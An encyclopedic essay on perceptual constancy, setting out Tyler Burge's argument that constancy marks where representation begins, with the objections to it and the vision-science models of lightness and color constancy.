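# Perceptual Constancy as the Threshold of Representation

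## Why sensory input does not settle what is in the world

Perceptual constancy is the capacity to perceive a thing's color, size, shape or some other property as the same while the stimulation reaching the senses changes. A sheet of paper still looks white when someone carries it from a sunny window into a dim corridor, although it reflects much less light there. Psychologists treat such cases as a standard part of the science of perception, but Tyler Burge, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives them a larger role. He argues in *Origins of Perception* (2010), and at much greater length in his book *Origins of Objectivity*, that perception is the most primitive kind of representation in the strict sense, the kind that can be accurate or inaccurate, and that the constancies distinguish perception from mere sensitivity.

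Many philosophers disagree that perceptual constancy marks the threshold of representation. Some think that a state can represent something just by correlating with it, or by having the biological function of correlating with it, even without constancy. Others deny that perception is representational at all. A newer dispute is whether artificial systems that classify photographs or produce text could meet Burge's criterion. All of these arguments go back to the same difficulty, which is that the energy reaching the senses is compatible with many different states of the world.

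### White paper in the shade, black paper in the sun

A *distal property* is a feature of the environment itself, such as the size of an object or the proportion of light that its surface reflects. *Proximal stimulation* is the energy that arrives at the receptors. For vision, this is the pattern of light on the retina, which is what the eye has to work with. Yet Balthazar observes in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* that visual experience generally represents the color, shape and size of distant objects rather than the state of the incoming light or of the retina.

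Take the shade of a piece of paper. The distal property here is *reflectance*, the fraction of the incoming light that the surface sends back. Suppose that a white paper has a reflectance of 0.9 and a black paper 0.09. What reaches the eye from either of them is *luminance*, the amount of light coming off the surface, and luminance is a product:

luminance = reflectance × illumination

A white paper with a reflectance of 0.9, lying in the shade where 100 units of light fall on it, sends 0.9 × 100 = 90 units to the eye. A black paper with a reflectance of 0.09, lying in the sun where 1,000 units fall on it, sends 0.09 × 1,000 = 90 units. A light meter would give the same reading for both, and for a gray paper with a reflectance of 0.45 under 200 units of light. Infinitely many other combinations of reflectance and illumination would also produce that reading, so the reading alone cannot determine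 either one.

The obvious reply is that nobody sees a patch of light on its own, and that the surroundings give away how strong the illumination is. There is a good deal in this, as an experiment on almost exactly this situation shows. Gilchrist (1988), in *Lightness contrast and failures of constancy*, fixed a large sheet of white paper, with a reflectance of 90 percent, to the wall of a small black alcove. He lit it strongly and hung a piece of black paper so that a sharp-edged shadow covered about half of the sheet. On the shadowed half he put a light gray square, and he asked observers to find its match among 16 gray samples on the lit half. Eight people who could see the whole alcove chose a median value of 7.5 on the Munsell scale, on which higher numbers are lighter. For eight others he hung a black screen in front of the alcove, with an opening that showed only the square, the samples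 and most of the paper around them. Through the opening came the same light as before, but the shadow now looked like black paper, and the median match fell to 3.0, a dark gray. (Gilchrist excused two further people from the first group, because they took the shadowed half for black paper even without the screen.)

The surroundings matter a great deal, but they do not give the problem a unique answer. If every surface in a scene reflected half as much light and the illumination were twice as strong everywhere, the luminance at every point would stay the same. Even an eye that measured the whole scene perfectly could not tell the altered scene from the original.

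### From three dimensions to two, and back

Space raises the same difficulty. Treat the eye as a pinhole with a flat screen behind it, at a distance *f*. A point in the world that lies *X* to the side of the line of sight, *Y* above it and *Z* in front of the pinhole then lands on the screen (ignoring the fact that the image is upside down) at

x = fX / Z and y = fY / Z

Anyone who knows the scene can work out the one image it produces, but different scenes can produce the same image. If *X*, *Y* and *Z* are all multiplied by the same positive number, that number cancels out of both fractions, so every point along a straight line through the pinhole lands on the same spot. A one-meter post at ten meters gives an image of the same height as a two-meter post at twenty, and a finger held at arm's length can cover the moon. Projection does not preserve distance, and no calculation on the image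 alone can recover it. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr note in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content* that infinitely many three-dimensional scenes, with objects of different sizes and shapes at various distances, could have produced any given two-dimensional projection.

Moving around an object narrows down its possible shapes but does not settle which one it has. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, consider someone who walks around a square table. Each retinal image could have come from a table of some other shape, and the whole sequence could have come from a table that was changing shape. A second eye narrows the possibilities further. But in the lecture that Barcellos (2026) translates into Portuguese in *Tradução do original “Origins of Perception”*, Burge holds that even all the proximal input together leaves open more than one physically possible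 cause.

Burge calls this the *underdetermination problem* and takes it to be the central problem of the psychology of perception. He separates two gaps. Proximal stimulation does not determine what in the environment caused it. It also does not mathematically determine which perceptual state the perceiver will end up in, since a different visual system could respond to the same light with a different percept. Vision scientists work mostly on the second gap, because they want the regularities by which an actual visual system gets from stimulation to percept.

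Touch has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes an example from the nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist. If you put two fingers on a table with a grain of sand under each, you suppose that there are two grains. If you press the fingers together with one grain between them, the same two nerves may carry the same sensations, but you suppose that there is only one grain. The difference must come from something other than those two nerves, and Helmholtz attributed it to our awareness of where the fingers are.

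### Constancy and illusion

People cope with all this so well that they rarely notice it. The table looks square from the doorway and from the chair. A friend walking away does not seem to shrink, though her image on the retina does. Adams and Maher add an example from hearing, in which music from a loudspeaker at a fixed setting can seem to stay equally loud as the listener crosses the room, though the sound reaching the ears grows or fades. These are constancies, and each requires some way of resolving underdetermination. For the table to look square from the corner of the room, the visual system has to arrive at one shape out of the many that fit the image.

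The visual system favors some possible causes of a stimulus over others. Stephen Palmer, a vision scientist whom Ganson and colleagues quote, describes it as making "highly plausible assumptions" about the environment and the viewing conditions. Tables do not often change shape as people walk around them, so a process that discounts shape-changing tables will usually get the right result. It can still be wrong, because the stimulus does not guarantee that the favored cause is the actual one.

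On Burge's account, in Barcellos's translation, illusions occur when abnormal causes in the environment produce the same types of proximal stimulation that normal causes produce. The perceptual process may run as usual, with only the cause in the environment being different. Coliva (2012) quotes Burge as saying that whether a perception is veridical or illusory often depends on what in the world caused a given type of stimulation. For example, a white sheet with a hard-edged shadow, seen through the opening in Gilchrist's screen, sends the eye the same light that black paper next to white paper would, and people see black paper.

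Whether a cause counts as abnormal depends on the perceiver. A straight stick half under water looks bent, and philosophers have argued over this since Aristotle. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the vision scientist David Marr (1982) explains that human visual processing allows for many changes, such as uneven lighting, but not for the bending of light by water. He adds that he has never seen a philosopher ask about herons, which live by pecking at fish they first see from above the surface. Marr suggests that herons might correct for the bending.

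### What it is for a state to be accurate

Calling the bent stick an illusion implies that something has gone wrong, which presupposes a way for things to go right. Adams and Maher illustrate this with a story. John is hunting for a scorpion in the Arizona desert. He looks under a small rock, sees what looks like a scorpion and swings his net at it, but it is a plastic one that a graduate student left there as a joke. Frustrated, he sits down on a larger rock, and a real scorpion stings him.

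John's visual experience was inaccurate because it presented a scorpion under the small rock, where there was only plastic. According to Adams and Maher, it makes no sense to ask whether his pain is accurate, though one can ask how bad it is or what caused it. His visual experience has *accuracy conditions*, meaning that the world must be a certain way for the experience to be accurate. It has these conditions whether or not the world meets them, which is why John's experience can be *of* a scorpion, in the sense that matters here, when there is no scorpion in front of him.

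Burge also uses the wider term *veridicality conditions*, which covers both accuracy and truth. He calls beliefs and sentences true or false, but perceptual states only accurate or inaccurate, because he thinks there is empirical reason to deny that perception has the structure of propositions. An animal might therefore perceive accurately without believing anything.

Burge qualifies the contrast with pain. The painfulness of a pain does not seem to involve perception, but its felt location often does. People locate their pains in the body through proprioception, the sense of bodily position, which has its own constancies. One experience can therefore have an aspect that can be assessed for accuracy and another that cannot. For this reason, Burge prefers to classify particular capacities, rather than whole senses, as perceptual or non-perceptual.

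Accuracy and underdetermination are closely tied, as the philosopher John Haugeland explains in the passage that serves as the epigraph to Adams and Maher's essay. A mere response, he says, can equally well count as a response to any of several things: the plastic, the scorpion shape, the light, or the activity in the retina. It also cannot be mistaken, since "a response is just whatever response it is to whatever is there." Recognition is of something definite and can be mistaken, and Haugeland thinks these two features depend on each other. Unless there is some definite thing the perceiver is supposed to be recognizing, nothing could make the recognition right or wrong. A theory of perceptual representation therefore has to explain why John's state concerns scorpions out in the desert and how it can be wrong about them.

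### From Helmholtz to Marr

The modern form of the problem is usually traced to Helmholtz. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an older "projection" theory held that objects impress themselves directly on the nerves, like a key pressed into wax. Helmholtz's teacher, Johannes Müller, rejected this theory because people see one scene although each eye has its own image, and because the images on the retina are upside down. He attributed the fit between sensation and object to the inborn configuration of the nerves. Helmholtz proposed that sensations are signs of their causes, not copies, and may resemble them as little as a written name resembles the person named. The mind gets from signs to things through what he called unconscious inferences, which it learns to make through experience. He also applied the idea to the shade of surfaces. On Gilchrist's summary, he held that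 the luminance of a surface means nothing until an unconscious inference places it within a framework of perceived illumination.

The physiologist Ewald Hering disputed Helmholtz's account for decades. Hering thought that the ability to merge two retinal images into one spatial scene is inborn and merely matures. He also objected to the theory of signs, because he believed that perception gives direct access to real objects. The two disagreed more about explanation than about experimental results. In his 1878 lecture *The Facts of Perception*, Helmholtz described the underlying question as one that philosophy and natural science share: "In what way do our ideas correspond to reality?"

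A century later, researchers ran into this difficulty when they tried to program computers to see. Marr joined one such group in the early 1970s, at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Edges that matter for the three-dimensional layout of a scene often produce no change of intensity in the image, while texture and uneven lighting produce many changes where there is no edge. Some researchers limited themselves to matte white toy blocks on a black background and found even those difficult. Marr credited the American psychologist James Gibson with asking the right question, namely how people get constant perceptions from continually changing sensations. Gibson answered that the brain picks up invariants, relations in the light that stay the same as the observer moves. Marr replied that detecting invariants is a hard information-processing problem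 and that Gibson had badly underrated it. Marr himself treated vision as a series of computations that start from an array of light intensities and recover more objective properties of the visible surfaces. Burge dates the maturity of the science of vision from this period.

Marr used the word "representation" broadly. He thought it "quite proper" to apply it to the image itself, the array of intensities at the receptors. He also applied it to the housefly, whose visual system he described as a handful of fast, rigid control loops. One makes the fly land when its visual field expands quickly enough. Another steers it toward small moving patches, with settings that suit another fly a few inches away, so it sometimes chases a falling leaf or a distant elephant. Marr wrote that almost all the information involved is "subjective." For example, it includes the angle that a target fills in the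 fly's visual field, but not the target's size.

If the intensities at the receptors already represent, then representation begins wherever there is a receptor, and Burge thinks this blurs an important boundary. In the lecture that Barcellos translates, he notes that plants are sensitive to light, single-celled paramecia to chemicals, and water pumps to the level of a liquid. Their states correlate with something, often usefully, but on his view none of those states is accurate or inaccurate in the way that John's sight of the plastic scorpion was. This leaves the question of when a sensitive system begins to represent.

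## Burge's criterion: representation begins with perceptual constancy

Burge argues that a sensory system represents when it has perceptual constancies. His account of what happens between light reaching the eye and someone seeing a thing in the world helps explain why he thinks so.

### From light on the retina to a perception

Vision scientists usually start from an idealized image, which gives the intensity of light of each wavelength at each point on the receptor plane. The receptors register this image with some loss, mainly through blur, and the result is roughly a two-dimensional array of values. Burge counts this as *sensory registration*, a state that correlates with something and has a biological function but has no accuracy conditions. Many biologists and psychologists call such states representations. Burge doesn't think this usage is wrong in itself, but he objects, in Barcellos's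 translation, that the word then adds nothing to a description in terms of correlations, causes and functions. One could just as well treat an organism's DNA as a more or less accurate representation of its body, or a planet's orbital state as a representation of its usual path.

The registered array fits many scenes, yet people normally see one. Burge's *formation laws* are the regularities that take a perceptual system from registrations to a perceptual state, and they favor some possible causes of the stimulation over others. In the earlier example of the one-meter post and the pinhole eye, y = fY/Z, so the post's image is *f*/10 high from ten meters away and *f*/5 high from five. The visual system may also register something that usually varies with distance, such as the texture of the ground in between. Rearranging the equation gives Y = yZ/f, so a law that combines image height with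 such signs of distance can produce a perception of a one-meter post in both cases. Where the texture is misleading, the same law will produce an illusion.

The perceiver does not apply these laws and need not know them. According to the review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge holds that a visual system no more represents its formation principles than the solar system represents Kepler's laws. The transitions happen automatically and unconsciously inside the perceptual system, but the resulting perception belongs to the whole animal, which can use it to find food or get around an obstacle.

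In the example, the doubling of the image is due to where the observer stands, while the height belongs to the post. Burge calls the separation of the two *objectification*. Formation laws in effect distinguish patterns in the registrations that are probably accidents of the perceiver's situation from those that probably go with a specific feature of the environment. Burge thinks this distinction, rather than the amount of computation, makes a system perceptual, since some non-perceptual systems are very complex and well adapted.

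The resulting state picks out a particular thing and attributes something to it. When someone sees the post, one element of the state singles out that post, and another, a *perceptual attributive*, attributes a height to it, roughly as a predicate would. Either element can fail, because there may be no post there, or the post may have a different height.

Why does the state attribute a height and not, say, a pattern of light? Burge and Muñoz-Suárez (2014) discuss this question in the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*. Burge's general view, *anti-individualism*, is that most mental states are the kinds of states they are partly because of the individual's relations to a wider environment. Animals ate, mated and navigated before any of them could represent, and the kinds of things that mattered in those activities are the first candidates for what perception is about.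 Patterns of stimulation are poor candidates, and so are philosophers' inventions such as aggregates of undetached rabbit parts. These considerations rule out whole categories but don't settle what any given state represents. For a state to represent a particular feature, Burge says, the perceiver must be able to discriminate that feature, and the discrimination must be embedded in perceptual capacities, basically constancies.

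### The definition and its two halves

Burge defines perceptual constancies as capacities to represent a particular or an attribute systematically as the same despite significant variation in the registration of proximal stimulation. His examples include lightness, shape and location. A bat using sonar, for instance, can place things at a certain distance and direction even though different kinds of things there send back very different echoes. Constancies don't require concepts or beliefs, and Burge finds them in animals as simple as bees and spiders.

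Different perceptions can represent the same shape. A round plate looks different at a slant than it does head-on, but both perceptions represent it as round. Coliva (2012), in her *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity*, quotes Burge's comparison of constancies to "Fregean informative identities". The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that someone can know both the morning star and the evening star and still be surprised to learn that they are one planet, because the two names present it in different ways. On Burge's view, a constancy likewise involves different presentations of one thing, though without names or sentences. The distinction between what a state represents and how it represents it therefore applies even to the simplest perception.

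Burge's criterion is that a sensory system is perceptual if and only if it has perceptual constancies. Schulte (2021), in *The nature of perceptual constancies*, gives this claim as one reason philosophers have taken up perceptual constancies in recent years. Burge explains in the article that Barcellos translates that the two halves of the criterion differ a lot in status.

He calls the "if" half trivial because a constancy is by definition a capacity to *represent* something as the same, so a system that has one already represents. This is presumably why he can write in *Origins of Objectivity*, without relying on experimental results, that constancies are "certainly sufficient" for perception.

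The substantive part of the criterion is the "only if" claim that there is no perception without constancy. Burge treats it mainly as an empirical conjecture about the perceptual systems that exist today. If a sense has no constancies, he thinks, scientists can explain what it does without mentioning accuracy. He also leans toward the stronger claim that a capacity with no constancy at all, which could not represent any feature of the environment under varied stimulation, would by its nature not be perceptual. He bases this claim too on a judgment about when scientists need to talk of accuracy, not on an analysis of the word "perception". One perceptual system without constancies would refute the conjecture, but a critic would have to show that the best explanation of that system needs states with accuracy conditions.

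### Why filters and averages do not count

Burge insists that not all selectivity is constancy. All senses are insensitive to some changes in stimulation. They filter out noise and average over receptors, and animals habituate, or stop responding to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. If constancy were just a steady response to varying input, nearly every living thing would have it, and it could not mark where representation begins.

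His reason is that perceptual systems allow for different variations when they perceive different attributes. To see the shade of a surface correctly, a visual system has to allow for changes in illumination, and to see the surface's size it has to allow for changes in distance. Burge says non-perceptual systems tend to have the same tolerances whatever they are sensing. The white paper in the shade and the black paper in the sun, for example, both sent 90 units of light to the eye. Averaging the readings over a few seconds would smooth out a flicker in either signal, but both averages would still be 90. The averaging isn't directed at reflectance or any other feature of the paper.

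Burge thinks that four factors are enough to explain non-perceptual senses: the proximal stimulation, the mathematical operations on what the receptors register, the correlations between sensory states and the environment, and the biological usefulness of those correlations. The same factors are enough for plants and amoebas. Explanations of perception also refer to states that are accurate or inaccurate about specific features of the environment.

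Burge does not say in general terms what separates a constancy from other kinds of stability. He says that this would be an interesting project but that he won't attempt it, because "perceptual constancy" is a theoretical term for a natural kind that psychologists have discovered. In *Shape, Perspective, and What Is and Is Not Perceived* (Burge and Burge, 2022), he and his son Johannes, a vision scientist, make the related point that scientific definitions usually come at the end of inquiry. Chemists, for instance, worked with gold long before anyone could define it by its atomic number.

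Burge acknowledges that his account would be circular as a definition of perception, but he denies that he is offering a definition. His conjecture that all actual perceptual systems have constancies is not circular, since it could turn out to be false. However, checking for constancies is not enough to find out whether a device represents, because one would first have to know whether its stable states are representations.

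Attribute-specific processing is a somewhat useful independent mark of constancy, but it doesn't decide every case. A camera with automatic exposure can make a sheet of paper look equally bright in a dim room and in full sun by adjusting the exposure of the whole image. Because the adjustment applies to the whole image, the camera seems to be a filter on Burge's account. Yet the paper's brightness in the photographs corresponds to its reflectance better than the light reaching the lens did. To explain why this isn't a modest lightness constancy, Burge would have to fall back on the claim that the camera can be explained without accuracy conditions.

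So the criterion can be no more secure than Burge's reading of the science. Coliva finds his distinction illuminating but suspects that it is a rational reconstruction, because scientists often use "representation" for states without accuracy conditions. Olin (2016), in *Burge on perception and sensation*, goes further and argues that Burge has not secured a distinction between perception and "mere" sensation, despite all the empirical literature Burge examines.

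### Taste, smell and finding the way home

Saltiness is one of Burge's examples of a sensation without constancy. The tongue's response correlates so directly with the salt in the food that no constancy is needed. People can still often tell where on the tongue a taste is. Burge attributes this to an interaction between taste and proprioception, which also locates pains. He thinks it makes no difference whether this ability belongs "inside" the sense of taste, because he classifies particular capacities rather than whole senses. Even vision has many non-perceptual aspects, and smell might have perceptual ones if researchers found constancies there.

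Burge is blunter in *Origins of Objectivity*, where, by Coliva's account, he classes smell and taste as non-perceptual systems because the chemical blends that reach the nose are too amorphous and those in the mouth are already proximal. Any constancy of taste would then have to come from concepts. Coliva points out the odd consequence that an animal without concepts presumably could not taste the same taste in different parts of its mouth.

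On Burge's account, an animal can home on a beacon without perceiving it. Suppose the receptors on the animal's right side register more light than those on its left. It turns right, compares again, and repeats this until it reaches the source. Moths and paramecia do something like this with light, and crickets follow mating calls. We can explain this behavior using only the intensity of the stimulation and its place on the body, without appealing to any state that could be wrong about where the source is.

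Path integration is a harder case. An ant that walks three meters east and then four meters north can head almost straight back to its nest, five meters away. To do so, it has to keep something like a running total of its movements in each direction. The inputs may be only the effort of each step and the strain on its joints when it turns. Burge accepts that the total corresponds to a distance and a direction, and that such systems evolved because of this correspondence, but he denies that the correspondence amounts to representing space. He argues that calculation cannot give spatial significance to inputs that involve no constancy. When the inputs are spatial perceptions, as in many animals, he counts the whole system as representing space.

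Salmon have caused the most disagreement. They cross thousands of miles of ocean to spawn in their home streams, finding much of the way by smell. Burge concedes in *Origins of Objectivity* that their sense of smell mimics a constancy of direction, but he still calls it non-perceptual because, as far as anyone knows, it has no state that determines both the direction and the distance of anything. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece objects that he is judging smell by the standards of vision. Salmon pick out the odor of their home stream from shifting mixtures after a long absence, and they can hold back for long periods on the way while the odor keeps reaching them, so they aren't simply reacting to it.

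The objection is good as far as location goes, since a sense could have constancies for other features. But the homing behavior doesn't show whether the salmon's state attributes an odor to the stream or only classifies the chemicals at its nose. Burge's distinction between perceiving and registering depends on this difference.

### Views that ask too much of the perceiver

Burge thinks the threshold for representation is too low if every state with the function of carrying information counts as a representation. He spends many more pages of *Origins of Objectivity* on philosophers who set the threshold too high, and he calls their shared position *individual representationalism*. According to the definition quoted in *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness*, an individual can represent objectively only if it also represents the "constitutive conditions on objective representation". On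 this view, a creature can perceive a stone as a thing in the world only if it already has some grasp of what makes the stone one.

Bertrand Russell held an early version of the view Burge opposes. He thought people are first aware of sense data, private items such as patches of color, and reach physical objects only through descriptions they construct in thought. Burge's main opponents came later and explained representation mainly through language and concepts. On Burge's reading, Peter Strawson required general criteria for recognizing a body as the same one over time, and Gareth Evans held that a state carrying information becomes perceptual only within a framework of concepts. Willard Van Orman Quine tied reference to objects to a mastery of plurals, pronouns, identity and quantifiers ("all", "some"). Donald Davidson, Burge's dissertation supervisor, required a concept of objectivity,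 and with it beliefs about beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* entry traces Burge's resistance to such "hyper-intellectualization" to his short 1975 criticism of David Lewis's account of convention.

Burge replies that a condition can hold without the perceiver representing it. Infants and many animals perceive bodies and shapes, though they have no concept of objectivity and no quantifiers. His opponents wanted the individual to distinguish, by thinking, what belongs to the world from what belongs to oneself. The perceptual system already does this in a limited way through its formation laws. Burge uses constancy as the threshold for representation, which includes babies and excludes plants.

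Burge's readings of these philosophers are open to dispute. Coliva argues that Evans meant his conditions to apply to thinking about particular things, not to perceptually discriminating them. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece adds that Quine credited animals with innate standards of similarity, and that Davidson described the basic situation, in which two creatures react to a common stimulus, as prelinguistic. It still calls Burge's case against the general trend "devastating". That seems fair, because even if Evans didn't hold the view Burge attributes to him, anyone who makes perception depend on language or on a concept of objectivity has to deny perception to most of the animals studied in vision science.

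### Later refinements

In *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge called the distinction between sensation and perception a "cut in nature". He described its edges more cautiously in a 2017 talk, *Some Remarks on Perceptual Constancies*, where he said that constancies mark a "ragged, unsharp, but deep and momentous joint in nature". This leaves room for borderline cases such as smell. He also said that the joint divides mental sensory states from sensory states that are not mental in any plausible sense. Pain fits this division badly, because it is clearly a mental state but its painfulness involves no constancy. Burge might say that consciousness makes pain mental, since he elsewhere ranks consciousness and representation as the most important psychological kinds.

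Constancy remains central in Burge's *Perception: First Form of Mind* (2022), whose third chapter is titled "Perceptual Constancy: A Central Psychological Natural Kind". Most of the new material concerns states above the threshold of representation. Burge develops a formal semantics that specifies what the parts of these states pick out and attribute, and he explains how this structure fits into an iconic, or picture-like, format. He also covers how perceptual categorizations form and how perception differs from memory, imagination and thought.

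Burge and Burge apply the book's account of how perceptions represent to a dispute about slanted plates. Morales, Bax and Firestone reported in 2020 that people take longer to tell an ellipse from a circle when the circle is rotated so that both cast the same elliptical image. They concluded that people perceive a "perspectival shape" as well as the real one. The Burges reply that shading, visible edges and other cues also differed between the conditions, so the delay cannot be attributed to shape. They agree that a slanted plate looks elliptical in the sense that the shape of the retinal image affects how a person sees it. But they hold that the person perceives a round plate at a slant and only senses the elliptical image.

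## How human vision recovers lightness and color

On Burge's account, formation laws govern how a perceiver gets from registered light to a perception of a surface. Vision scientists have proposed many such laws for color and for *lightness*, the perceived shade of a surface from black to white. Some proposed steps only rescale the signal, while others give the right result only if the lighting or the surfaces meet certain conditions. The difference matters because, as Ganson and colleagues point out, *Origins of Objectivity* relies on a contrast between supplementing a poor input and merely transforming it. Burge counts mere transformation as "computation without representation".

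### Turning the receptors up and down

Color vision starts with three types of cone, receptors that are most sensitive to long, middle and short wavelengths. The response of the long-wavelength cones to a surface is

L = ∫ s(λ) I(λ) R(λ) dλ

where, at each wavelength λ, *s* is the cones' sensitivity, *I* is the intensity of the illumination and *R* is the surface's reflectance. The other two responses, *M* and *S*, differ only in the sensitivity. Light and surface are mixed together in all three numbers, just as they are in luminance. Morimoto (2024), in *Mechanisms of human color constancy underpinning stable visual perception*, gives the example of a purple surface that produces responses of 1.00, 0.79 and 0.72 under orange light, but 0.49, 0.48 and 1.00 under bluish light.

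In the nineteenth century, the German physiologist Johannes von Kries suggested that each type of receptor adjusts its own sensitivity to compensate:

L′ = g₁L, M′ = g₂M, S′ = g₃S

Each *g* is a gain, like the volume setting on a radio. Gains of about 2.04, 1.65 and 0.72 would turn Morimoto's second set of responses back into the first. If the scaling works, the same three gains will correct the responses to every other surface under that light.

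No mathematical law guarantees that von Kries scaling works. Morimoto calculated the cone responses to 1,576 natural objects and color samples under a warm natural light and a cool one. For each type of cone, the responses under the two lights were almost exactly proportional, so a single gain per cone type removed nearly all of the change. This happens because real surfaces and natural light vary smoothly across the spectrum. The same correction often failed for imaginary surfaces with extreme reflectances. *Spectral Sharpening of Color Sensors* also describes von Kries scaling as a reasonable approximation for natural scenes, and adds that in a newer version of the model each gain depends on all three cone signals.

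Choosing the gains is harder than applying them, because the right gains depend on the color of the light, which the eye can't measure separately. One method uses the *gray-world assumption* that the surfaces in a scene average out to gray, so any tint in the average must come from the light. Morimoto shows how this can succeed or fail. In a simulated scene of varied colors, the average gave an estimate of 1.00, 0.78 and 0.32 for the light, close to the true values of 1.00, 0.80 and 0.35. In a mostly green scene, the objects pulled the estimate toward green, and the corrected picture came out too blue. Another method assumes the brightest surface is white and uses its color as the estimate for the light, which fails if that surface is yellow.

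Highlights on glossy objects are another clue, because they have the color of the light itself. A tomato that looks orange also suggests that the lighting is unusual. Even a white room in red light differs from a red room in white light, because red light makes the redder surfaces brighter than the others.

### Comparing neighboring surfaces

A single set of gains for the whole view can't correct a scene that is partly in shadow. Comparing neighboring surfaces gets around some of this difficulty. The psychologist Hans Wallach found in 1948 that two disks of different luminance look equally light if each has the same luminance ratio to its own background, as Soranzo and Gilchrist (2019), in *Layer and framework theories of lightness*, recount. A disk of 50 units on a background of 100 would match a disk of 5 on a background of 10. Ratios are useful because the illumination cancels out:

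(R₁ × I) / (R₂ × I) = R₁ / R₂

The cancellation requires the same *I* on both sides of the edge. Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, and John McCann tried to deal with uneven lighting in their 1971 *retinex* model. The model takes the luminance ratio between each point and the next along a path through the image. It treats ratios very close to 1 as exactly 1, which discards gradual changes, and multiplies the remaining ratios to compare surfaces that are far apart. It then scales the results so that the highest value counts as white. For color, it does this separately for long, middle and short wavelengths.

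Suppose a white wall sends 200 units of light to the eye near a lamp, fading gradually to 100 at its far end. A gray cupboard there, with half the wall's reflectance, sends 50. The retinex discards the gradual fading and keeps the sharp step from 100 to 50, which gives the correct reflectance ratio of one to two. Comparing the cupboard directly with the bright end of the wall would give one to four.

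This method would fail on Gilchrist's shadowed alcove, because the shadow had a sharp edge, which the retinex would treat as the edge of dark paper. People who could see the whole alcove did much better. *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination* (Flachot, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that on computer-rendered scenes with shading and shadows, a retinex model estimated reflectance less accurately than a baseline that simply rescaled the raw luminance.

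This kind of failure led several theorists, including Gilchrist, to propose that the visual system classifies edges. On this view, it treats some edges as changes of surface and others as changes of light, and builds a separate map of each. Computer scientists developed this idea into algorithms for "intrinsic images". Experiments on depth support the general idea that perceived lighting matters, since changing where a surface seems to lie also changes which other surfaces seem to share its light. Soranzo and Gilchrist describe cases in which a change in a surface's apparent depth shifted its lightness almost from black to white with no change in the retinal image.

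### Anchoring, and black paper that looks white

Ratios leave one thing open. If one surface reflects twice as much light as another, they could be white and middle gray, or middle gray and dark gray. In 1999 Gilchrist and colleagues proposed an *anchoring theory*, on which the visual system groups together surfaces that appear to be in the same light and treats the highest luminance in the group as white. Since white paper reflects about 90 percent of the light, the rule is

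perceived reflectance = (target luminance / highest luminance) × 0.9

Suppose three papers lie side by side under 200 units of light: a white one with a reflectance of 0.9, a gray one of 0.45 and a black one of 0.09. They send 180, 90 and 18 units to the eye. Dividing each luminance by the highest gives 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and multiplying these by 0.9, the white paper's reflectance, gives all three reflectances. If a cloud cuts the light to 50 units, the luminances fall to 45, 22.5 and 4.5, but the calculation gives the same reflectances without an estimate of how strong the light is.

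If we remove the white paper and restore the 200 units of illumination, the gray paper has the highest luminance. The rule therefore gives it a reflectance of 0.9, and the black paper gets 18/90 × 0.9 = 0.18. If we remove the gray paper too, the black paper has the highest luminance and gets 0.9. The rule thus predicts that a black paper alone in a spotlight will look white until a whiter paper appears next to it.

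This is the *Gelb effect*, which the psychologist Adhémar Gelb reported in 1929. According to *A cortical edge-integration model of object-based lightness computation*, a charcoal paper alone in an intense spotlight looks as white as a real white paper would. Adding a gray paper makes the charcoal one look darker, and the gray one now looks white. Adding a white paper makes both look darker. Anchoring theory explains this result but did not predict it, because the effect was already known.

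The simple rule also fails to explain a result from 1995, when Cataliotti and Gilchrist hung a row of five squares, from black to white, in a spotlight and the black square still looked light gray. According to anchoring theory, the visual system averages two values for each square, one computed within the spotlight and one against the whole view. The squares are so much brighter than the room that all of them count as white against the whole view. Both values are 0.9 for the white square, so averaging doesn't change it, but they are 0.09 and 0.9 for the black square, which therefore shifts the most. If the visual system had only misjudged the strength of the spotlight, all five squares would have shifted by the same factor.

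Under this explanation, once the spotlight is 30 times as bright as the room, even the black square should count as fully white against the room, and making the light still stronger should have no effect. Soranzo and Gilchrist later reported that the perceived range of grays kept shrinking as the light grew stronger. They concluded that the wider scene does influence lightness, but not through the averaging that the 1999 theory proposed.

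Rooms of a single color are another problem for the highest-luminance rule. In 1983 Gilchrist and Jacobsen showed people two miniature rooms, one with everything in it painted white and the other with everything painted black. The rule implies that both should look white. The white room did, but the black one looked middle gray. Luminance varied much more across the black room, and the visual system seems to use this contrast, which the rule leaves out.

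### Putting a number on constancy

Psychologists often measure constancy by asking someone to adjust a patch in one light until it matches a patch in another. The *Brunswik ratio*, named after the psychologist Egon Brunswik, expresses how far the setting has moved from a match of the light toward a match of the surface:

constancy = (setting − luminance match) / (true reflectance − luminance match)

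Suppose the true reflectance is 0.6 and a patch of 0.2 would send the eye the same amount of light as the original. If the observer chooses 0.5, constancy is (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.75. The ratio is 0 if the observer matched the light and 1 if the observer matched the surface. Results in between are cases of *under-constancy*, which some philosophers have used in arguments about whether constancy marks the beginning of representation.

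The number depends partly on the formula. Flachot and colleagues use the Thouless ratio, which replaces each quantity with its logarithm, and the same setting of 0.5 would then score 0.83. Color settings can also miss sideways, in a direction unrelated to the change of light. The Brunswik ratio ignores these sideways errors. Another common measure, the color constancy index, divides the whole error by the size of the color shift and subtracts the result from 1, so it counts every memory error as a failure of constancy.

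In *Color constancy in real-world settings*, Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024) simulated an observer with perfect constancy but imperfect memory, using memory errors of up to about 5 units and an average color shift of about 24 units. The Brunswik ratio was close to 100 percent, but the color constancy index averaged only about 80 percent. Many earlier experiments had found a ceiling of about 80 percent, so noise may account for some of the constancy that seemed to be missing in them.

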